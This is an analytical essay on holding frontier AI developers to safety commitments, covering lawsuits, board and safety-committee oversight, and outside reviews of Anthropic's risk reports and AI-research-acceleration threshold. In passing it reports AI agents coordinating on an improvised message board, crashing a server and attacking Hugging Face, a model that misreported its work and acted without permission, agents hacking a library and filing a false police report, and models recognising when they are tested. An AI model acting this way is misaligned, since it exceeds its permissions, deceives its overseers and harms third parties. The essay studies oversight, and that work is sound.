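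The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of any improper gains, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted the people who were misled instead. If there were 100,000 of them, the maximum would be $500 million, far more than the state could get for a single violation of SB 53.

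### Suits over ChatGPT's safety

Other states had already used consumer-protection law against OpenAI. On 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others.

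OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that it would work with the states on rules for the whole industry. If a court accepts the states' account of OpenAI's earlier statements, these changes would not answer the deception claim, because a safeguard added in 2026 doesn't make a misleading statement from 2025 true. The changes may still persuade a judge that there is less need for an order.

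Florida sued first, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state's complaint has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Its Attorney General blames OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" and careless release of the product for harms that include suicides and mass shootings. To win damages for such harms, Florida would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused them, which is harder than proving that a statement was misleading.

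All nine suits concern a chatbot and its users, so they mostly don't test whether OpenAI kept its promises about catastrophic risk. But the plaintiffs in some of the October suits also ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would set a condition on development that OpenAI could not amend. The request is ambitious for a consumer-protection case, and the judge would first have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment.

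The states have reason to think such cases can produce results. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, noted that the suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A settlement can change a company's conduct without a trial, but it usually leaves the allegations unproven, so overseers can't cite it as a finding that the company broke the law.

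Private groups have also sued. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They say that companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models had acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

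The nonprofits could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can do that. The Unfair Competition Law does allow private suits, but the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is about danger to the public, so the case could fail without a ruling on whether the companies acted safely.

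### Liability for statements that a company has since replaced

The suits against OpenAI rely on the rule in deception law that a court assesses whether a statement was misleading when the company made it. The company can't fix a misleading statement by editing the page later, so the law is useful when commitments keep changing.

How far this reaches depends on the kind of statement. Suppose Larch wrote in January that it monitored every test of its models, and it did not. That was a false statement of fact, and Larch would remain liable for it after rewriting the page. If Larch also promised to call in outside experts before a release but never meant to, the promise was deceptive from the start. If it sincerely meant to, and announced in February that it had changed its mind, people who relied on the promise would have a much weaker claim.

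A company can also be liable for changing a promise and applying the change to people who relied on the original. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had then rewritten its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. The company settled and agreed not to make such retroactive changes without customers' consent. The comparison with safety frameworks is imperfect, because a privacy policy protects identifiable people who handed over their information, whereas nobody gives a developer anything in exchange for a promise to test whether a model can help build weapons.

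Investors do hand over money, and securities law gives them stronger rights. Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. If the registration statement contained a materially false statement when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to make it accurate, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

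In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic could sell shares under a registration statement containing this passage, then rewrite the threshold in 2027 so that the company no longer counts as having met it. The rewrite might comply with the RSP's amendment rules, but an investor who sued over the S-1 would ask whether the passage was accurate and complete when the registration statement took effect, under the threshold as it then stood. Anthropic and its underwriters therefore have a strong reason to keep a record of that threshold and of the evidence for saying it had been met.

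The investor would still have a difficult case, because the passage is partly a prediction. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The investor would have to show that Anthropic did not hold the opinion, that the opinion included a false fact, or that Anthropic misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion. For example, it could matter if Anthropic's researchers had told management that progress was much faster or slower than the S-1 implied.

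Securities law also protects investors, not the public. An investor must have lost money to bring a claim, and a company best protects itself by disclosing that it may change course. If Anthropic clearly warns buyers that it may loosen its safety policy at any time, loosening it does not deceive them. An overseer can use an S-1 as a dated record of what a company said about its policy, backed by penalties for misstatements, but not as a promise that the policy will last.

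### The White House Accord

The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, again relies on voluntary promises. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

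Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by a fixed date more easily than they can monitor the Seoul promise to explain how governments take part in testing. But the commitment is voluntary, and a company that misses the deadline would face no penalty under the accord. A company that falsely told the public it had hired an independent auditor could be liable for deception, as it could for any other false statement.

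The auditors' usefulness will depend on the standards they check companies against. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until those standards exist, auditors may be able to check a company only against its own rules.

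## Can boards hold management to earlier safety commitments?

Courts and regulators usually learn about a release after it has happened. A board of directors can stop one beforehand. To hold management to an earlier safety commitment, its directors need:

- notice of a release while they still have time to act
- a record of the rule then in force and of any changes since
- information that doesn't come only from the managers they are judging
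- the power to delay the release

A board's power over management is of little use if the directors don't know what management originally promised. Suppose the managers of Larch, the hypothetical developer, show the board only the weakened February version of its safety promise and report that the new model complies. The directors could then approve, in good faith, a release that the January version would have ruled out.

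### What OpenAI's directors were not told

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance, according to Helen Toner, who was then a director. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner also accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board.

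OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The review had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman in 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. This finding doesn't contradict Toner's account of the launch. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since ChatGPT was a refinement of models that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI also had not yet published a safety framework that the launch could have breached.

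A test of GPT-4 in India was a clearer breach, because such deployments needed approval from a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Microsoft tested the unreleased model in late 2022 without that approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had used an early version and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

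Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In both cases the rule had stayed the same, but the directors could not rely on management to tell them whether the company had followed it.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", not a wish to slow its work. Employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Toner and other directors left. The board had used its strongest power over management and failed. Delaying a single release would have been a much smaller step and easier to defend to the staff.

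### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. In August, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining the committee, Altman was still a member and the committee's job was to make recommendations. The next month Altman left, and the committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. Company leadership would still brief the committee on safety tests, Peters reported for The Verge.

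The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have objected to the change, so they were able to set conditions. Delaware's are summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General (2025) put similar ones in a memorandum that OpenAI signed:

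- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
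- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives any safety information that its directors get.
- The nonprofit must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

OpenAI can't amend these conditions the way it can amend its Preparedness Framework. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. But the attorneys general mostly specified who makes decisions and left open the standard for making them. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify California when it changes a capability threshold, so management could rewrite the rules the committee uses to judge a model without taking away any of the committee's powers.

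The conditions also do little to give the committee information independent of management. The committee's chair sees what the company's directors see, which is mostly what management shows them. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the safety committee had ever halted a release, and Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

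Kolter later answered under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, Kolter testified to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee's requests for information had also delayed a model in practice many other times, and Kolter recalled no pushback from the company. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But without the models' names or the reasons for the delays, outsiders can't tell whether the committee was enforcing a published commitment or acting on its own view of the risk.

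### What the committee did about Astra

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a warning can fail to reach a board of directors. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the agents, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

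When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the decision to continue never went beyond the on-call staff, the committee's power to halt a test would have made no difference.

The committee's part in the Astra decisions is also unclear. *Path to Astra* explains why OpenAI had delayed the model and why it now considered the safeguards sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with its *Safety overview* (2026). Neither document mentions the committee. The committee's approval right covers a decision like this, so it presumably reviewed the release or at least chose not to block it. But outsiders can't tell what evidence it saw, or whether it asked how the safeguards compared with the Critical standard that OpenAI's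 framework had left undefined.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, a manager, explained the later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a dangerous product. A nonprofit committee partly answers this objection because its members owe their duty to the mission, but they are still directors of an OpenAI organisation, and most have also sat on the board of the business.

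The committee has become more independent since Astra's release. On 9 September, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Until then, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the company's board.

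The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second such director. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two. California's memorandum instead refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. California may well accept the appointment anyway, since it serves the same purpose.

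The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. This matters more now that OpenAI has split up the central team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biology and cybersecurity work into the teams that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable case for the move, which is that the people closest to a model may act on a warning that a central office would only record. But a central team also gives a board a second source for checking what the builders report, and directors who lose it need staff or outside experts to replace it.

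### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board approves changes to its RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it planned for the number of directors they elect to rise in stages to a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024.

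Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Trust can't veto them. The directors the Trust elects can vote against a change, but they must use their own judgement rather than follow the trustees' instructions. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the Trust could object but could not block the change.

Version 3.2 of the RSP expanded the Trust's oversight from 29 April 2026. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can also request an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This approval matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. However, Anthropic still proposes the candidates, so trustees who reject a lenient reviewer can't appoint a stricter one themselves.

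The Trust's main weakness is timing. Risk reports come out every three to six months, and an outside review takes longer still, so the trustees may get an independent opinion only after customers are using the model. The RSP does not require the board or the Trust to approve a release unless Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could affect the Trust by changing who the shareholders are. Under the arrangement announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Public investors may have less patience with a body that can slow the company down. How much this matters depends on the size of the supermajority and on who holds the votes. If the founders keep shares with extra votes, for example, outside investors may be unable to weaken the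 Trust without them, which would make the founders' own commitment to it more important.

### When employees know first

OpenAI's directors learned about the test in India from an employee in a hallway conversation, which is an unreliable way for a board to find out about a breach. Anthropic has set up a formal process, in which a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the RSP and staff can report possible violations anonymously. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on these reports and on protecting the people who make them. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help employees who are worried but unsure what the RSP requires.

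A report still has to reach someone outside management. The RSP of October 2024 called for a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer directly to one or more directors. The officer would investigate other complaints and regularly update the board on substantial ones. Directors would therefore learn about most problems from a member of management, who would also decide which ones were substantial.

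The reporting policy also changes with the RSP. Anthropic wrote that the 2026 update "aligns with RSP Version 3.0". In January, an employee who thought Anthropic was about to build a model without the required safeguards could have reported a threat to the promise to pause. By March, the same employee would have had to find a breach of the new text. A channel for reporting violations isn't designed to handle an employee's disagreement with the board over changing the rule.

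### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Shareholders of Delaware companies can sue directors who ignore serious problems, under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Caremark* that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said that directors violate this duty if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

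Few of these claims succeed, but two from 2019 show what makes one strong. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, and the company's board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. OpenAI would be hard to sue on this ground because its board has a safety committee.

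*Clovis Oncology* is closer to the problem of broken commitments. The company's protocol for a drug trial counted a tumour's response only if a later scan confirmed it, but managers also reported unconfirmed responses. Shareholders alleged that the directors saw this and did nothing, and the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. The shareholders could point to a fixed protocol, backed by federal drug regulation, that the board could not rewrite to match the results.

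The directors of an AI developer can usually rewrite its safety policy. If Larch's board votes to weaken the promise, it has made a business decision, and courts presume that directors make such decisions in good faith and on an informed basis. The old promise no longer applies after the vote, so a shareholder would have to challenge the vote itself rather than accuse the directors of ignoring the promise. The shareholder could do this by showing, for instance, that the directors had a conflict of interest or knew that the change would break the law.

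A breach of a policy that is still in force may not be enough either. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders accused its directors of neglecting cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

California's SB 53 could help with this problem, because directors who knowingly let their company break its published framework would be letting it break the law. But this protects only the version of the framework currently in force.

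Shareholders bring a *Caremark* claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't bring one. OpenAI's nonprofit is unusual because Delaware's Attorney General represents its beneficiaries, whom the state describes as "all of humanity". The Attorney General doesn't need to own shares or wait for them to lose value, so is much better placed than a shareholder to ask whether the directors looked after the public's safety.

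A listing would make one other kind of suit easier to bring against Anthropic. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can claim that its directors failed to balance profit with its public purpose, but they must normally own at least 2% of the shares together. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. But the directors would win if their decision was informed, free of conflicts and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board that weakened a safety policy after careful discussion would probably meet that test.

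### Can a board judge well without a fixed rule?

The law's deference to directors reflects a reasonable view of what boards are for. A rule may be wrong within months of being written, and a director who has heard the arguments can make a better decision than one who only checks a score against a limit. The attorneys general took this view when they let OpenAI's committee halt a release that the thresholds would permit. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its own work and acted without permission. The company's framework set no numerical limit for either fault, so a board that only checked compliance would have missed both.

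Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic openly drop a promise it wouldn't keep, and a board might too. If Anthropic's directors believed the company would never pause, the old promise gave them a standard that management would try to argue its way around. They might learn more from seeing management's real reasons for continuing development.

This works only if the board receives the reasons in a form that directors can test. Larch's managers could make a good case each time they loosened the company's limit, and a director who joined halfway through would have no reason to ask why the company once stopped at 60. So directors need the old rule, even if they don't intend to enforce it, because seeing it prompts them to ask what has changed.

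Good judgement in a boardroom is also hard to recognise from outside. A demanding committee and a compliant one could both approve most releases and keep their discussions private. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". The closest thing to such evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony about two delays, which became public because of a lawsuit. OpenAI could provide more in the public report on its mission that its agreement with California requires at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the first report when the committee delayed a model or required new safeguards, and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

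## Can outside evaluators judge risk without a fixed threshold?

When a board approves a release without a fixed rule, outsiders rarely learn its reasons. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to put some of its reasons in writing. In its risk reports, the company argues for its estimate of how dangerous its models are, and outside experts review the argument. Neither step requires anyone to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

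Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, abandons its limit of 60 laboratory problems and instead argues that its new model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Larch could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause one, that it has no tendency to act against people's wishes, or that monitoring would catch it in time. A reviewer would examine the evidence for each claim and ask whether the claims together support "very unlikely". The answer is a judgement, so overseers need to know what the reviewer saw, who could edit the review and what would change the reviewer's mind.

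### From sabotage reports to risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot assessment of whether its models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accompanied it. METR had read both redacted and unredacted drafts, but it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

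At the time, Anthropic's RSP had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Whether a model fell short of the threshold was becoming a matter of opinion. So when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Judging whether one model is clearly better than another is much easier than judging whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

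Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the promise to pause, turned these occasional documents into regular risk reports. According to Anthropic, each one describes what the models can do, the specific ways they might cause a catastrophe (threat models) and the safeguards in place, then explains how these fit together and how much risk remains. Each report must also address any gap between Anthropic's protections and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. In some circumstances Anthropic must appoint outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve, and show them the report with few or no redactions.

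The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, including one that only its staff could use. It makes separate arguments about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also describes failures that an overseer would not find in a capability score. Mowshowitz's outline in *Anthropic Risk Report* lists two of them: a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

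### Right conclusions and weak arguments

METR's reviews of these documents treat two questions separately: whether the risk is low, and whether the developer has shown that it is.

In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a lot of non-public evidence, including an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

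METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This reasoning is sound, but a reviewer can use it only after people have had the model for some time.

The reviews also record how an argument changed. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 between 11 February and 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. A reader who saw only the final report would not know what the first one lacked.

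In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

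The reason METR agreed matters more to an overseer than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, that conclusion stops holding once Anthropic trains a sufficiently capable one. METR's judgement therefore depends on a capability threshold, but nobody has specified where it lies. The review also appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by then. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a new model that behaves better than an old one on the same test may only be better at noticing the test.

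### Evaluators inside the company

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after it commented, but the review's independence still depended partly on Anthropic's restraint.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

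Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests are especially important for a baseline because different evaluators' impressions, formed months apart, are hard to compare.

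*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto, but the company kept a right to redact. In METR's first large assessment under this kind of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, which is better than an unmarked omission, but they still can't tell whether that evidence supports the finding.

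### Two years of progress in one

METR used its access to examine a threshold with an unusually definite baseline. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic set its AI research threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". These dates are fixed, unlike the "historical rates" that Google DeepMind adopted. But readers noticed that the sentence could mean doubling either the rate at which models' capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

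The two readings are far apart, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to show. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The calculation goes like this:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
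2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

On the assumptions in the first two steps, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as fast, and overall progress would speed up by 20% to 30%. Anthropic said that its clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. But for anyone who had read the sentence as being about productivity, the clarification raised the threshold from a doubling of researchers' output to roughly a tenfold increase.

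By July 2026, according to Cotra's summary, the threshold had two parts. First, Anthropic must observe, or expect to observe, capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

### Why Anthropic found it hard to rule out

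A developer can't run this test on a single model before release. The rate of progress depends on the whole company, and a change in the rate becomes visible only after several models. By then, the company may have been past the threshold for months.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

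In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the assessment. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

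Their main public measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one scale. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025, their central estimate would mean a rise of 19 points in the year after that.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the past |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
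| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

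The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone would be consistent with progress jumping once, with Mythos, and otherwise continuing at its old pace. The internal models rule that out. Mowshowitz added that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

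### What the public could not see

METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate bears on the second part of the threshold, but outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research.

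Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if the evidence explains how the company doubled its pace, publishing it could help others do the same. But the same material would show whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

Tadepalli (2026) challenges the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a different input.

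Tadepalli's model calculates the pace of progress by multiplying labour to the power of 0.55 by experimental computing power to the power of 0.45. If AI quadruples the labour, progress becomes 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadruples its experimental computing power, progress becomes 4 times as fast, and an analyst who overlooked the new computers would attribute far too much of the speed-up to AI. But AI may have caused both increases, if the company bought the computers to keep up with its more productive staff. In Cotra's paraphrase, the policy requires only that the speed-up be "plausibly" due to AI, so even a share below half might be enough. No one can settle the question publicly without the redacted figures, and perhaps not even with them, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

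### Met by expectation

In early November, Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible because nobody can measure a doubling until after it has happened. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could have argued for months about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. A company that acts on its expectations doesn't need to settle that first.

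But an expectation is harder for an overseer to check, particularly when the company has redacted details of its forecasts. Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether it had crossed the threshold earlier, and Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that it had. If that is right, Anthropic may have been wrong in August when it wrote "not yet", and a declaration about future models does not correct that statement. Either way, the practical consequences were limited, because meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

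### Did a baseline in past progress help?

The threshold helped METR more than it helped the public. Because it combined a number with a time period, METR could use figures from Anthropic's private report to calculate a value of 1.97 and object to how Anthropic had described those figures. METR could hardly have done that if the policy had referred to "substantial acceleration". Tadepalli and Cotra could also disagree with others about specific quantities, even without access to the company.

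The threshold was more precise than any available measurement of progress. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, while the original wording referred to 2018 to 2024. If AI was already speeding up research in METR's comparison period, then 1.9 is too low an estimate of the change since the earlier years. If progress in that period was unusually slow, which METR considers possible, 1.9 is too high. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that further improvement barely registers. Comparing new progress with past progress requires a scale that works for both old and new models, and each new model makes such a scale harder to maintain.

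### How much an audit can establish

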